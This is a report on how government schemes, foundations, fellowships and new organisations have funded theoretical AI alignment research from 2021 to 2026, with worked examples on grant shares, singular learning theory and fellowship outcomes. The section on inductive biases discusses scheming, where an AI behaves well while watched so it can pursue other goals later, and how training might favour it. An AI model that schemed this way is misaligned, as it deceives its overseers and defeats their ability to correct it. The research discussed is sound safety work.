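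UK AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* includes projects well outside computer science. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, is studying AI in hazardous industries, and Gina Neff at Queen Mary University of London is studying how workplaces can counter AI's risks.

A project on "parity" by Nick Hawes, a roboticist, and Ruth Chang, a philosopher, both at Oxford, is the closest to alignment theory. Two options are on a par when neither is better but they aren't exactly equal. Suppose a patient can't rank surgery against medication, and the surgery then becomes slightly less painful. If the two had been exactly equal, surgery would now be better. If the patient still can't rank them, they were on a par. Thornley's prize-winning idea for the shutdown problem also depends on an agent that doesn't rank certain pairs of outcomes, so theorists could find a good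 account of parity useful, even though the money came from a scheme about resilience.

UK AISI's Challenge Fund opened on 5 March 2025. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* gives its total as £5 million. My Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund* lists alignment as one of four priorities, along with control, safeguards and societal resilience. With grants of £50,000 to £200,000, the fund could pay for 25 to 100 projects. UK AISI wanted projects that had a clear route to impact and would not happen without its money. It assigned each shortlisted team a research sponsor, as it later did in the Alignment Project.

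The government promised to announce the winners within 12 weeks of opening. UK AISI's *Grants* page listed no winners in May 2026, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the fund went to alignment, let alone theory. The same page listed the 20 systemic projects as under way and did not mention a second phase.

| Scheme | Budget | Awards | Asked for theory or new disciplines? | What it mainly funded |
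|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20m | 11 in the first round, averaging $990,000 | Theory, if tied to a working system | Robustness |
| DARPA, AIQ | No total in the call | "Multiple" | Yes, theory of capabilities | Prediction and evaluation |
| CIFAR, Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$27m | 24, mostly C$100,000–165,000 | Yes, social sciences and humanities from late 2025 | Reliability, misinformation and governance |
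| UK AISI, Systemic AI Safety Grants | £8.5m, with £4m in the first phase | 20, up to £200,000 each | New disciplines | Social resilience |
| UK AISI, Challenge Fund | £5m | £50,000–200,000 each | Alignment was one of four priorities | No published list of awards |

### What government money can do

Governments can reach established academics more easily than private funds can. A tenured professor has a salary and mainly needs money for students and a reason to change subject. An NSF grant provides both, and comes from an institution that every American department knows. A four-year award can also support a doctoral student through most of a degree, whereas many private grants for alignment theory last six months or a year.

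Public funding can also make a research subject more respected. NSF normally has three to ten outside experts review a proposal, so a young researcher who wins a grant can show a sceptical department that people in the field take the work seriously. NSF wanted to create a community around safe learning-enabled systems, and it required an annual meeting of grant-holders, who could bring students. This respect goes to the subject the agency funds, so NSF's programme probably did more for research on robot safety than for the theory of deceptive AI.

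Government agencies can also limit donors' influence over which projects get funded. Open Philanthropy could observe NSF's reviews but not choose the winners, and its staff could not take part in any proposal. The Alignment Project was less strict and let funders score applications by their own criteria.

### What limits it

Eligibility rules shut out many people who already work on alignment theory. NSF accepted applications only from American universities and certain American non-profits. CIFAR's 2025 call required applicants to hold a post at a Canadian university. UK AISI's Challenge Fund was open to researchers in any country, but only through a university or non-profit. Independent theorists couldn't apply to any of these schemes on their own.

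The Challenge Fund, like the Alignment Project, pays monthly in arrears. A team that costs £15,000 a month must therefore cover at least the first month itself, which a new non-profit with no reserves might not be able to do. UK AISI may make one advance payment, but only in exceptional circumstances.

A measurable target can help a funder of theory, although milestones suit predictable work better than the search for a definition. DARPA's 5% target directly tests whether a theorem about performance is useful in practice, but nobody has an equivalent test for theorems about a system's goals.

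Political priorities can also change during a programme. When CIFAR announced its first grants in June 2025, CKPG Today's *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption* (2025) described them in the context of a worldwide shift in attention from safety to adoption. In Britain, the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute weeks before the Challenge Fund opened, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology promoted the fund as a way to increase public confidence and economic growth. Private foundations change priorities too, but ministers have to defend spending to voters, and a tool that detects forged evidence is easier to defend than a theorem about agents that don't yet exist.

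## How much room did private foundations' calls for proposals leave for theory?

Private foundations can fund people whom most government schemes turn away, such as theorists without a university post. But their calls for proposals usually include a list of topics, and applicants shape their ideas to fit it. Open Philanthropy published a short list for alignment research in 2021 and a much longer one in 2025.

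### The 2021 baseline

Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* was limited to projects that "work with deep learning systems", meaning large neural networks. Its four research directions were measuring and forecasting risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, and making models truthful and honest. Anyone, including independent researchers, could apply for up to $1 million over two years.

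Open Philanthropy's 2021 call had no research direction devoted to theory, though some theoretical projects could have fitted the directions listed. In a footnote, Open Philanthropy acknowledged other possible approaches, such as arguing from a system's internal structure or training that its objectives would stay acceptable even when people could no longer judge its work. Theorists who study inductive bias ask much the same question, but it was not among the call's directions.

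Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists 24 recipients and $16.6 million in total funding. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and funds most of what Open Philanthropy recommends. Eight recipients worked on truthfulness, seven on human feedback, six on interpretability, two on measuring risks and one on another topic. Since 22 of the 24 were at universities, the call probably did more to spread alignment research across institutions than across methods.

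Funding established academics to run experiments may also draw in people who later work on theory. Surya Ganguli at Stanford received one of the interpretability grants and now shares an Alignment Project award for testing a theoretical approach to training, though there is no evidence that the first grant led to the second.

### The 2025 list

Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million in five months through *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), with more available if the applications were good enough. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, and most grants would be between $50,000 and $5 million.

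Open Philanthropy said it wanted both safety techniques for AI agents near human level and techniques that would still work on systems far beyond that level. It doubted that any existing technique was good enough for the more advanced systems, and thought the problem seemed to require "fundamental research toward a more principled theory" of how AI systems behave. Theorists make a similar case for their own work.

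The list of 21 research areas had a different emphasis. Open Philanthropy starred the areas it was especially eager to fund and put a dagger on those where it would set a high bar. It advised applicants with a choice to avoid the areas with a dagger. In the table, an area counts as theoretical if, according to its description, Open Philanthropy mainly wanted general models, definitions, arguments or entirely new agendas instead of experiments on existing models.

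| | Starred | Unmarked | Daggered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Other | 7 | 9 | 1 | 17 |
| Total | 8 | 10 | 3 | 21 |

The four theoretical areas are estimating rare misbehaviour from a model's internals (starred), the study of inductive biases (unmarked), conceptual clarity about the risks of powerful AI (daggered) and new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence (daggered). Some of this sorting is debatable, since a moonshot could turn out to be experimental and "toy models" for interpretability could count as a fifth theoretical area. Either way, theoretical areas made up about a fifth of the total and most of those marked with a dagger.

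The one star was also conditional, because Open Philanthropy (2025) described rare misbehaviour in its detailed guide to the areas as a favourite topic "for researchers with strong theoretical backgrounds".

### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

Ordinary testing misses rare failures. Importance sampling, which Bei Jiang's Alignment Project team may use, helps only if testers can find dangerous prompts to oversample. Open Philanthropy was more enthusiastic about "activation extrapolation", which tries to estimate the rate of failure without an example of one. Researchers run ordinary prompts, record the model's activations (the numbers that pass between its artificial neurons), and estimate how often those numbers would reach a state that produces the failure.

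Suppose a model misbehaves whenever some score computed from its activations rises above 0. Over 10,000 ordinary prompts the score averages −5, with a standard deviation of 1, and never reaches 0. A tester who sees only the model's answers can conclude that it probably fails less than once in 3,000 prompts, while one who sees the scores can fit a bell curve to them and estimate one failure in about 3.5 million.

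The second estimate is far more precise, but it may be wrong. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 puts the model in a different state, where the score averages +1. Most of those prompts would cause a failure, so the true rate would be about one in 115,000, or 30 times the estimate. A sample of 10,000 prompts has only a 10% chance of including one of these prompts.

Researchers therefore need a theory of how activations behave where they have no data. Open Philanthropy preferred projects that could check their estimates by brute force. In the example, researchers could run 100 million prompts through a small model. They should see about 29 failures if the bell curve is right and about 870 if the second state exists. Such checks make this one of the easier kinds of theory to fund, because an evaluator can tell whether a method works without following its mathematics.

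### What training tends to favour

The study of inductive biases has no such simple test. Open Philanthropy wanted to know, among other things, how likely training is to produce scheming, in which an AI system behaves well while people are watching so that it can pursue other goals later. One of its suggested projects starts from the "speed prior", a rule that favours programs that run quickly.

Solomonoff's idealised predictor halves a program's weight for every extra bit of length. Suppose an honest program takes 100 bits to write and a scheming one takes 90, because the schemer needs only a simple goal and can reason out how to look honest. Solomonoff's rule favours the schemer by 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024 to 1. But the schemer has to do that reasoning every time it answers. If it takes 4,000 steps where the honest program takes 1,000, and the rule also divides each program's weight by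 its number of steps, the schemer's advantage falls to 256 to 1. If the rule instead halves the weight for every extra step, the honest program is overwhelmingly favoured.

The prediction depends on how training trades simplicity against speed, and nobody knows which rule, if any, best describes real training. A neural network isn't a program with a length in bits, and a standard language model does about the same amount of computation for each word it writes, however hard the question. Theorists would first have to work out what corresponds to length and time in a network.

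Open Philanthropy also suggested comparing real deep learning with idealised theories of it, such as singular learning theory. This theory describes how the shape of a model's loss function, which measures its errors, determines what the model learns. Applicants could not rely heavily on unrealistic assumptions and had to check that real networks didn't commonly violate their claims. Much of agent foundations would fail these requirements because it deliberately sets aside how particular systems work.

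### The funder's reasons

Open Philanthropy thought it made more sense, wherever possible, to answer questions about today's language models with thorough experiments than with mathematics. It made an exception for questions that would require searching every possible input, and expected these to become more important as systems grew more capable.

It was also concerned that fundamental research might take too long, but saw three ways the work might still become useful in time: dangerous systems could take many years to appear, society could deliberately slow AI development, or AI assistants could speed up the research. It planned for all three but presented none as certain.

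Open Philanthropy's other reason concerned its own staff. It said that work on conceptual clarity, including research on the nature of agency, had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and that it "may lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals from off-target proposals". It repeated the caveat about expertise for moonshots and for the third area marked with a dagger, new model designs that would be easier to understand.

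Open Philanthropy required applicants proposing moonshots to have a strong record of progress in a difficult field with little feedback, and to make a persuasive case that the central problems were tractable. Its 2016 review of MIRI had left it unsure how valuable the theory was, so a high bar was reasonable. But a funder that can't recognise good proposals will reject some of them whatever bar it sets, and a higher bar mainly favours applicants who already have a reputation.

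It did offer would-be moonshot researchers planning grants of three to six months to write a fuller proposal, talk to advisors and find co-founders. This was a sensible way to deal with its uncertainty, because 300 words are rarely enough to explain a new research agenda to an outsider.

### Where the money went

Open Philanthropy published the names of the people it funded through the 2021 call. For the 2025 call, outsiders have to piece together the results from individual grant descriptions, few of which mention the call. One that does is for a $1.1 million grant to Redwood Research, a nonprofit known for its work on AI control, to support collaborations with outside researchers. Good Ventures describes these projects as related to the 2025 call but doesn't list them.

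The clearest grant for theory is $1.65 million over three years to the University of Texas at Austin. According to Good Ventures, it supports work led by Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, on several topics that combine AI safety and computational complexity theory. The grant is worth about £1.2 million, more than the Alignment Project's usual maximum of £1 million. Longterm Wiki's *The University of Texas at Austin* (2026) dates it to May 2025, when Open Philanthropy was still deciding on applications, so it could have come through the call, but Good Ventures doesn't say whether it did. Complexity theory also wasn't one of the call's 21 areas, although Open Philanthropy had said it expected to fund some work outside them.

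A page of Open Philanthropy's public grants list allows a wider estimate. It shows 25 grants, apparently from the first half of 2025, that total about $29.6 million, including Aaronson's. Twelve of them, worth about $22.4 million, went to governance, forecasting, advocacy, general training and similar work. The other 13, worth $7.1 million, went to technical research, benchmarks or security testing.

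Among these 13, a grant counts as theory if its title or recipient is mainly associated with general mathematical accounts of AI systems. The two that qualify are Aaronson's and a $1,557,000 grant for the operating expenses of Timaeus, which applies singular learning theory to neural networks. Timaeus also runs many experiments, so a stricter rule would exclude it. A second Texas grant, for $885,000, is titled only "AI Safety Research" and might count under a looser rule.

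| Grants counted as theory | Amount | Share of technical grants | Share of all 25 grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson only | $1.65m | 23% | 6% |
| Aaronson and Timaeus | $3.21m | 45% | 11% |
| Both, plus the second Texas grant | $4.09m | 57% | 14% |

The middle row is the best guess, but the range shows how much the estimate depends on one or two decisions. A single large grant for experiments could also have changed it. If the page had listed the $1.1 million for Redwood, theory's share of the technical money would have been 39% instead of 45%.

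These figures cover a few months of grants and can't represent the call, which may have funded few of the 25. Even if the Aaronson and Timaeus grants both came from it, they would make up only 8% of the planned $40 million. The two grants do show that the marks on a list are a poor guide to spending. Open Philanthropy made seven-figure grants for theory in the same months that it was telling most applicants to try something else. Both went to people with established reputations, which is what a funder would do if it doubted its ability to judge theory from written proposals.

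### Calls with a broader aim

Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropic organisation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, launched a $10 million AI safety science programme in 2025 to support foundational research. The projects on its page *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* include a toolkit for creating benchmarks, a study of privacy when several AI agents work together, and an attempt to formalise defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. The prompt injection project is the closest of these to theory. On this page, "fundamental" seems to mean work that applies to many AI systems, whether it relies on proofs or tests.

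In 2026 Schmidt Sciences offered much larger grants, with one tier of up to $1 million for focused projects and another of $1 million to $5 million or more for interdisciplinary teams working over several years (Griffin, 2026, *Schmidt Sciences Offers Up to $5M for Trustworthy AI Research*). Applicants could also ask for computing power. Grants of this size suit theorists who want to test their predictions on large models, but they are of little use to a mathematician working alone.

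The Cooperative AI Foundation funds research on a narrower subject, how AI systems with different objectives can avoid conflict and work together, and theory made up a larger share of its early grants. Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) lists 12 grants made up to December 2024. Five are mainly theoretical and account for a little over a third of the money. They include $500,000 for Vincent Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon, which studies the game theory and decision theory of advanced AI agents, and $123,682 for Joseph Halpern at Cornell to develop a definition of intention.

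Another of the five, led by Ariel Procaccia at Harvard, asks how an AI system should act for a group whose members want different things. One of his two approaches uses Nash welfare, which multiplies people's benefits together instead of adding them, so the system doesn't have to decide whether one person's "9" means as much as another's. Suppose one policy gives two people benefits of 9 and 1, and another gives them 4 each. The first policy has the higher sum (10 against 8), but the second has the higher product (16 against 9). If the first person reports benefits on a scale ten times larger, the sums become 91 and 44, which widens the first policy's lead. The products become 90 and 160, which are in the same ratio as before.

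The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* (2025) left room for theory about what several people or agents should do together, but generally excluded work on aligning one AI system with one person. The foundation accepted only proposals within its listed areas and gave priority to two, both about understanding and evaluating what AI systems can do and tend to do. It also warned that theory with very restrictive assumptions was less likely to be relevant. Applicants needed neither a doctorate nor an institution, and the median grant was about £150,000, so the call was more accessible to independent theorists than any of the government schemes, as long as they worked on cooperation.

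The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports emerging technologies, funds unusual subjects. *Request for Proposals, AI Safety Grant* lists four areas: security technology, neurotechnology that could connect people with advanced AI, safe interaction among many agents, and the automation of research and forecasting. According to the institute's *Secure AI Grant*, the programme awards $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year, mostly in grants of $10,000 to $300,000, and individuals can apply. In 2025 the institute asked for more specific projects, including open-source AI agents that can read papers and run experiments. Neurotechnology is far from mainstream alignment research, so the programme diversifies the field's subjects, but the work it describes mostly involves building things.

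### Whose tastes a list reflects

Funders tend to list topics they understand. Their grants then produce more experts in those topics, some of whom go on to advise the funders. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its 2025 list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and said it wasn't meant to rank research by importance. When it shared the guide on the Alignment Forum, it called the guide "opinionated" and asked readers to comment on its priorities.

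Delegating the choice of grantees doesn't necessarily help. Open Philanthropy gave $12 million to FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, to make grants. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* says it can consider only researchers whom trusted experts have nominated, because its capacity for evaluation is limited. The four grants it lists all look experimental. They cover automated red-teaming, resistance to attacks, failures of robustness and explaining the decisions of superhuman game-playing systems. A theorist whom Open Philanthropy couldn't assess would probably do no better with a delegate that has the same expertise and finds candidates through personal recommendations.

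A list still tells outsiders what the funder thinks would help, and without one, evaluators would apply the same tastes in private. Open Philanthropy's daggers probably saved some theorists from writing proposals that had little chance. The harm a list does depends on how many other lists there are. UK AISI published its Alignment Project agenda a few months after Open Philanthropy's call. That agenda also followed its writers' interests, but they knew complexity theory.

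For theorists applying in 2025, having UK AISI as a second funder mattered more than any improvement to Open Philanthropy's list of research areas. A complexity theorist without Aaronson's reputation who found no fit among Open Philanthropy's 21 areas could apply to UK AISI instead. That option weakened in 2026, when UK AISI postponed a second round. Meanwhile, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, made its largest commitment to theory, $160 million for Resolution, outside any call for proposals.

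## Have fellowships brought other disciplines into alignment research?

Calls for proposals suit researchers who already know which alignment problem they want to work on. A biologist or lawyer who has never studied AI safety usually doesn't. An interdisciplinary fellowship pays such a researcher for a few months to learn the subject from an experienced alignment researcher and find out whether anything in their own field applies to it.

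The main example is the PIBBSS fellowship (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), run by an organisation now called Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt. Nora Ammann, who later took over ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, co-founded PIBBSS in 2021. Its premise is that people who study intelligence in brains, animals or societies know things that could help make AI safe. One 2023 fellow, Matthew Lutz, had studied how army ants hunt as a group. He looked for abilities that might appear in a group of language models but not in a single, more powerful one.

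### How the fellowship works

PIBBSS mainly recruits doctoral students and postdocs, though it also accepts people with similar experience but no degree. According to PIBBSS (2026), applicants don't need a project in mind, because they develop a proposal and find a mentor during the interviews.

The fellowship lasts about three months. Nora Ammann and Dušan Nešić (2024) reported that 18 fellows worked with 11 mentors in 2023. Most mentors took one fellow and some took two. A few fellows had no mentor because the organisers liked their ideas and trusted them to work alone. All fellows joined reading groups on AI risk beforehand, then worked remotely for half the programme and together in Prague for the other half. Each wrote three reports covering the project's goal, how it might reduce risk and how it might fail, and presented the results at a public symposium.

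The 2022 fellows received $3,000 a month. For summer 2026 in London, PrincInt offered $4,000 a month plus help with housing. A winter cohort of about 20 will work in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027 and receive $3,000 a month plus housing, workday meals and a return flight. PIBBSS estimated in a funding appeal on Manifund that each extra fellow costs about $30,000. At that price, the Alignment Project's average grant of about £450,000 would pay for about 20 more.

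Three months is rarely long enough to change careers, so in January 2024 PIBBSS began hiring affiliates, who do research for longer. An affiliate costs about $50,000 for six months, and PIBBSS had six when it wrote its fundraising appeal. It has since offered two-year postdoctoral posts in mathematics for AI safety with the Fields Institute in Toronto, at C$70,000–90,000 a year.

### Who came and who paid

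PIBBSS's first cohort had 20 fellows. About five were philosophers, four came from physics or the study of complex systems, four from neuroscience or cognitive science and three from biology. The others were a chemist, a computational social scientist and two economists. PIBBSS acknowledged that it had done badly at attracting people from law, political theory and similar subjects. Most of the 2023 projects also drew on natural rather than social systems. In 2025 PIBBSS added a track on cooperation among AI systems.

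Funding for the PIBBSS fellowship has been uneven. PIBBSS ran its first cohort on a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, and Open Philanthropy gave $239,000 in 2023. In 2024 the cohort fell to 12, and PIBBSS cut the closing retreat for lack of money. In April 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended three grants totalling $1,686,290, about seven times the 2023 grant (Good Ventures, *PIBBSS*, 2025).

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also supported PIBBSS, and its 2025 round shows how the S-process can help an unusual applicant. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $1,014,000 for PIBBSS. Three evaluators on one panel accounted for $1,002,000 of this, while the six on the main panel together recommended $12,000. The allocation from a simulated evaluator, which averaged everyone's preferences, was zero.

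$994,000 of the award was a matching pledge, which PIBBSS could collect only if it raised money from other donors. If the rate was one to one, it had to raise $994,000 from them to receive the full amount. Gavin Leech, a former volunteer on the admissions team, wrote on the Manifund page that PIBBSS usually had less than a year's funding in hand, although its strategy depends on a few long-term successes.

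### From neuroscience, mathematics and law

Adam Shai has a doctorate from Caltech and spent more than a decade studying how brains produce intelligent behaviour, most recently at Stanford. As a PIBBSS affiliate, he applied computational mechanics, a theory of what a system must keep track of to predict its future, to the neural networks behind chatbots. PIBBSS helped with the engineering for the experiments. Shai later founded Simplex, a research organisation that continues this work, and agreed to supervise newcomers in another training programme.

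Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor of mathematics at the University of Toronto, specialised in geometric analysis. As a 2024 fellow he worked on singular learning theory, calculating terms that its standard approximation leaves out.

As a simplified example, suppose a model has one setting, *w*, which can range from −0.5 to 0.5, and *w* = 0 fits the data perfectly. With 10,000 data points, any value of *w* with a loss, or error, below about 1/10,000 is practically as good. If the loss is *w*², the good values run from −0.01 to 0.01, which is 2% of the range. If it is *w*⁴, they run from −0.1 to 0.1, or 20%. The theory predicts that learning will favour the *w*⁴ shape because its good values are easier to find.

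| Loss | Share of settings that fit | Bits needed to specify one | Approximation's main term |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w*² | 2% | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| *w*⁴ | 20% | 2.3 | 3.3 |

The main term gives the correct difference between the shapes but is one bit too high for each. This error stays the same as the data grow, so it matters less in larger datasets, but researchers who compare models on limited data may need to know it. Liokumovich kept his post at Toronto and planned to work on the subject with his doctoral students.

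Gabriel Weil, an assistant professor of law at Touro University, used his 2023 fellowship to study how courts could make AI developers pay for risks that no insurer would cover. For example, releasing a system might carry a one-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm would be $100 million, but the developer could ignore most of it because it could never pay $1 trillion. The release might also carry a one-in-100 chance of a smaller accident that the developer would survive. If the developer expected a court to add $10 billion in punitive damages for that accident, it would face the full $100 million in expected costs before the release.

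Weil has kept his post and joined PIBBSS's board. His fellowship brought law into AI safety. His framework gives developers a reason to be careful but doesn't show them how to make a system pursue what they intend, so the fellowship diversified work on AI risk more than it did alignment research.

### What the surveys measured

PIBBSS has published several figures on how its fellowships went. All of them come from its own staff or from the mentors.

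| Cohort | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Organisers | 6–10 of 20 fellows made interesting progress on promising research |
| 2022 | Organisers | The fellowship made a significant difference to 12 of 20 fellows |
| 2022 | 10 of 14 mentors | 8 found it at least as good a use of their time as the alternative |
| 2024 | 8 mentors | 6 rated the outcome 7 out of 10 or higher |
| 2024 | 9 mentors | 8 were at least somewhat likely to want to mentor again |

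Mentors are scarce, and the fellowship couldn't continue if they found it a waste of time, so their answers are useful. But they help to choose their fellows and work closely with them, so they aren't neutral judges of the research. The organisers' estimate of 12 fellows rests largely on how little many of them knew about AI risk beforehand, so it shows who learned something new but doesn't show who went on to work on alignment.

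None of the figures has a comparison group. People who apply to an alignment fellowship are already interested in the subject, and some would have moved into it anyway. PIBBSS could compare its fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place. Suppose that two years later 40% of the fellows were doing alignment research, compared with 20% of the applicants who narrowly missed out. In a single cohort with 20 people in each group, that would be eight against four, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about 30% of the time. Detecting a gap of 20 percentage points reliably would take about 80 people in each group. PIBBSS now has more than 73 alumni, so it could come close to that number by following up everyone it has funded.

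### MATS and Iliad

MATS, the largest alignment training programme, instead chooses participants to fit the research its mentors already do, according to *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024) by Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS. Iliad, which began with a conference on alignment theory, recruits for mathematical ability. It scheduled a taught course in London for April 2026, covering subjects such as learning theory, agent foundations and debate, and paid participants' travel and housing costs. Those who did well could go on to a research fellowship that Iliad runs with PrincInt.

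| | PIBBSS | MATS | Iliad Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it chooses | Researchers from many disciplines | People who fit a mentor's research | Mathematicians, theoretical physicists and theoretical computer scientists |
| Length | About 3 months | 10 weeks, with an optional 4 more months | 3 months |
| Source of the project | The fellow and mentor together | The mentor's existing research | Individual research with a mentor |

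MATS can bring in people from any background, but its design mostly adds them to existing lines of research. Kidd estimated that about half of the technical research it supported was "basic" and half applied. He counted interpretability and evaluations as basic research alongside agent foundations, so even that half isn't all theory. The programme has also dropped "theory" from its name. SFF's 2025 list still uses ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, while Kidd's Manifund profile now gives Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security. The change is unlikely to attract more theorists, though a name is weak evidence of how many the programme trains.

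Kidd thought MATS was poorly suited to training "Connectors", people who link theory to experiments and sometimes start new lines of research. He thought they needed 12 to 24 months. He gave PIBBSS $25,000 from his regranting budget, partly because it supported Connectors. He said he didn't know how to evaluate such speculative work and would rather rely on experts.

Iliad comes closest to what John Wentworth wanted when he argued that the field should recruit physicists. It offers little to a biologist or lawyer, but its course covers several theoretical approaches, which should help a mathematician choose a problem before joining an existing project.

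### Do fellows end up in the usual jobs?

A fellowship can bring in people from many disciplines without changing what the field works on. Most PIBBSS fellows are finishing a doctorate or a postdoc, so they soon need a job. If most of the jobs involve experiments on language models, a physicist who came to work on theory may end up doing those experiments.

Kidd's account of the job market supports this worry. He wrote that there was little demand for Connectors, and that the main funders of technical safety research had moved towards applied work. PIBBSS couldn't keep all its fellows either, since it had six affiliates and took 12 to 20 fellows a year. Its 2026 announcement lists Anthropic, Google, UK AISI, Oxford and Harvard among the places alumni have gone, but not how many went to each. If most of them joined company safety teams, the fellowship has probably diversified the field's people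 more than its methods.

Fellows' projects also seem to have shifted towards existing AI models before any of the fellows applied for a job. Based on PIBBSS's published descriptions, about five of the 18 projects in 2023 mainly studied existing models, compared with about six of 12 in 2024. A few projects could be classified either way, and the change could be chance in groups this small, but the organisers also reported more work on current systems in 2024. The shift was partly deliberate, because the organisers had concluded after the first cohort that fellows working on prosaic alignment knew too little about machine learning, and had decided to give more weight to previous experience in the field.

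The need to publish also gives young researchers a good reason to avoid theory, because three months is often too short to prove a new theorem. Dovetail, a small theory fellowship, reported that it had produced no papers because it had no results yet. It thought that the papers from comparable programmes, including PIBBSS, came mostly from projects built around experiments.

Kidd worried that PIBBSS was moving towards mainstream interpretability and thought this would be a mistake, because the field needs somewhere for "weird ideas". Matthew Clarke's 2024 project is an example of what might be gained and lost in such a move. Clarke, a biomedical researcher, studied sparse autoencoders, a common interpretability tool that breaks a model's internal activity into "features". He found that features often appear together in uneven patterns rather than independently, which matters to anyone who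 treats each one as a separate unit. His scientific training may well have improved the research, but he was improving an established method, whereas Shai brought in a theory that few people in alignment were using.

The objection is weaker for senior researchers. In its Manifund appeal, PIBBSS highlighted four people it had helped move into AI safety: Shai, Liokumovich, Weil and Fernando Rosas, a complex systems researcher at the University of Sussex. Three kept their university posts and Shai founded his own organisation, so none of them had to take whatever job an AI company was offering. Rosas said that when he first looked at AI he saw only engineers building bigger and faster models, and that a PIBBSS retreat in 2024 changed his mind. ARIA has since funded a theory project he leads. PIBBSS chose these four to impress donors, so they don't represent its alumni as a whole. Still, a salaried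 professor can clearly work on a problem that no employer is hiring for.

Younger fellows can stay in alignment research only if someone pays them afterwards. One of them, Agustín Martinez Suñé, was offered a postdoctoral post in 2024 after using automated planning to seek safety guarantees for AI agents. The Fields Institute posts offer two years of theoretical work, but only in mathematics, so philosophers and biologists have to find funding elsewhere.

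## How were the theory organisations founded from 2023 to 2025 paid for?

Fellowships end after a few months, and theorists without a university post then need an employer. Several organisations started between 2023 and 2025 partly to employ them. The table covers four whose funding is at least partly public.

| Organisation | Founded | Research idea | First funder and sum | Later funders | Late 2026 |
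|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | October 2023 | How the geometry of a model's errors shapes what it learns | Manifund regrantors, $143,000 | SFF, Long-Term Future Fund, Open Philanthropy, UK AISI | Merged into Resolution |
| Simplex | 2024 | What a network must keep track of to predict its data | SFF, $74,000, after PIBBSS had supported its founder | SFF, $647,000 | Independent |
| LawZero | June 2025 | A "Scientist AI" with little agency | Several donors, about $30 million | Alignment Project | Independent |
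| Atlas Computing | 2023 | Tools for specifying and verifying what software does | Unclear | SFF, $2.8 million | Hosted by Convergent Research |

### Timaeus

In 2023 Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet and two colleagues asked for money on Manifund to spend six months testing an idea they called developmental interpretability. Most interpretability researchers study finished networks, but Hoogland's team wanted to watch a network's internal structure form during training, using singular learning theory to detect when it changed. They had no other funding, but they had just run a conference on the theory for about 40 people in person and 140 online, recorded more than 30 hours of lectures and published a research plan. Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, had published dozens of articles in related fields.

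The founders of Timaeus raised $144,650, including a single gift of $100,000, according to Manifund's transaction list. Nearly all of the money came from four regrantors: Evan Hubinger, Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch. When Timaeus launched that October, it named Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, as one of its two advisers. The other was David Dalrymple of ARIA.

Singular learning theory was easier to fund than most theory because it led to a number that researchers could measure, the learning coefficient. The two models described earlier each have one setting, *w*, and their losses are *w*² and *w*⁴. If researchers require an error 10,000 times smaller, the range of good settings shrinks 100-fold for *w*² but only 10-fold for *w*⁴. Since 100 is 10,000 to the power ½ and 10 is 10,000 to the power ¼, the models' learning coefficients are ½ and ¼. A lower coefficient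 means a simpler solution, which takes up more room among the possible settings.

Nobody can map the range of good settings in a network with millions of them, so Timaeus and its collaborators let the trained settings drift at random, with a constant pull back towards low error, and record how much the error rises on average. With the same amount of noise, it rises half as much for *w*⁴ as for *w*², which matches the coefficients. An outsider who couldn't follow the proofs could still ask whether the method worked on larger networks.

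The money arrived in this order:

| Date | Source | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Manifund regrantors and small donors | $144,650 |
| Late 2023 | SFF | $455,000 |
| By mid-2024 | Long-Term Future Fund and AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $200,000 |
| 2024 | SFF | $343,000 |
| 2024 | Donors on Manifund | $80,680 |
| January 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $1,557,000 |
| 2025 | SFF | $70,000, plus up to $206,000 in matching funds |
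| 2026 | SFF | $513,000, plus up to $316,000 in matching funds |

The SFF figures come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of grants. The $200,000 is an estimate of what remains of the $800,000 that Timaeus said it had raised by mid-2024. UK AISI also gave money, but the amount isn't public.

Timaeus said in its second appeal on Manifund, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, that its money would last until 1 January 2025. It asked for $670,000 over eight months, about three-quarters of it for staff and $55,000 for computing. It received $80,680, or 12%, nearly all from two gifts.

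Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and was one of the donors, wrote below the appeal that he gave because Timaeus had quickly built a strong team, and because he expected its members to notice a dead end and turn to something else. He didn't understand singular learning theory well enough to say whether the approach could work, and he was somewhat sceptical because he had seen other elegant approximations of neural networks explain little. He disclosed that he advised Timaeus informally and that Hoogland worked from an office FAR.AI runs. Manifund approved the grant, since it usually accepts conflicts of interest that donors declare.

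### The grants of 2025

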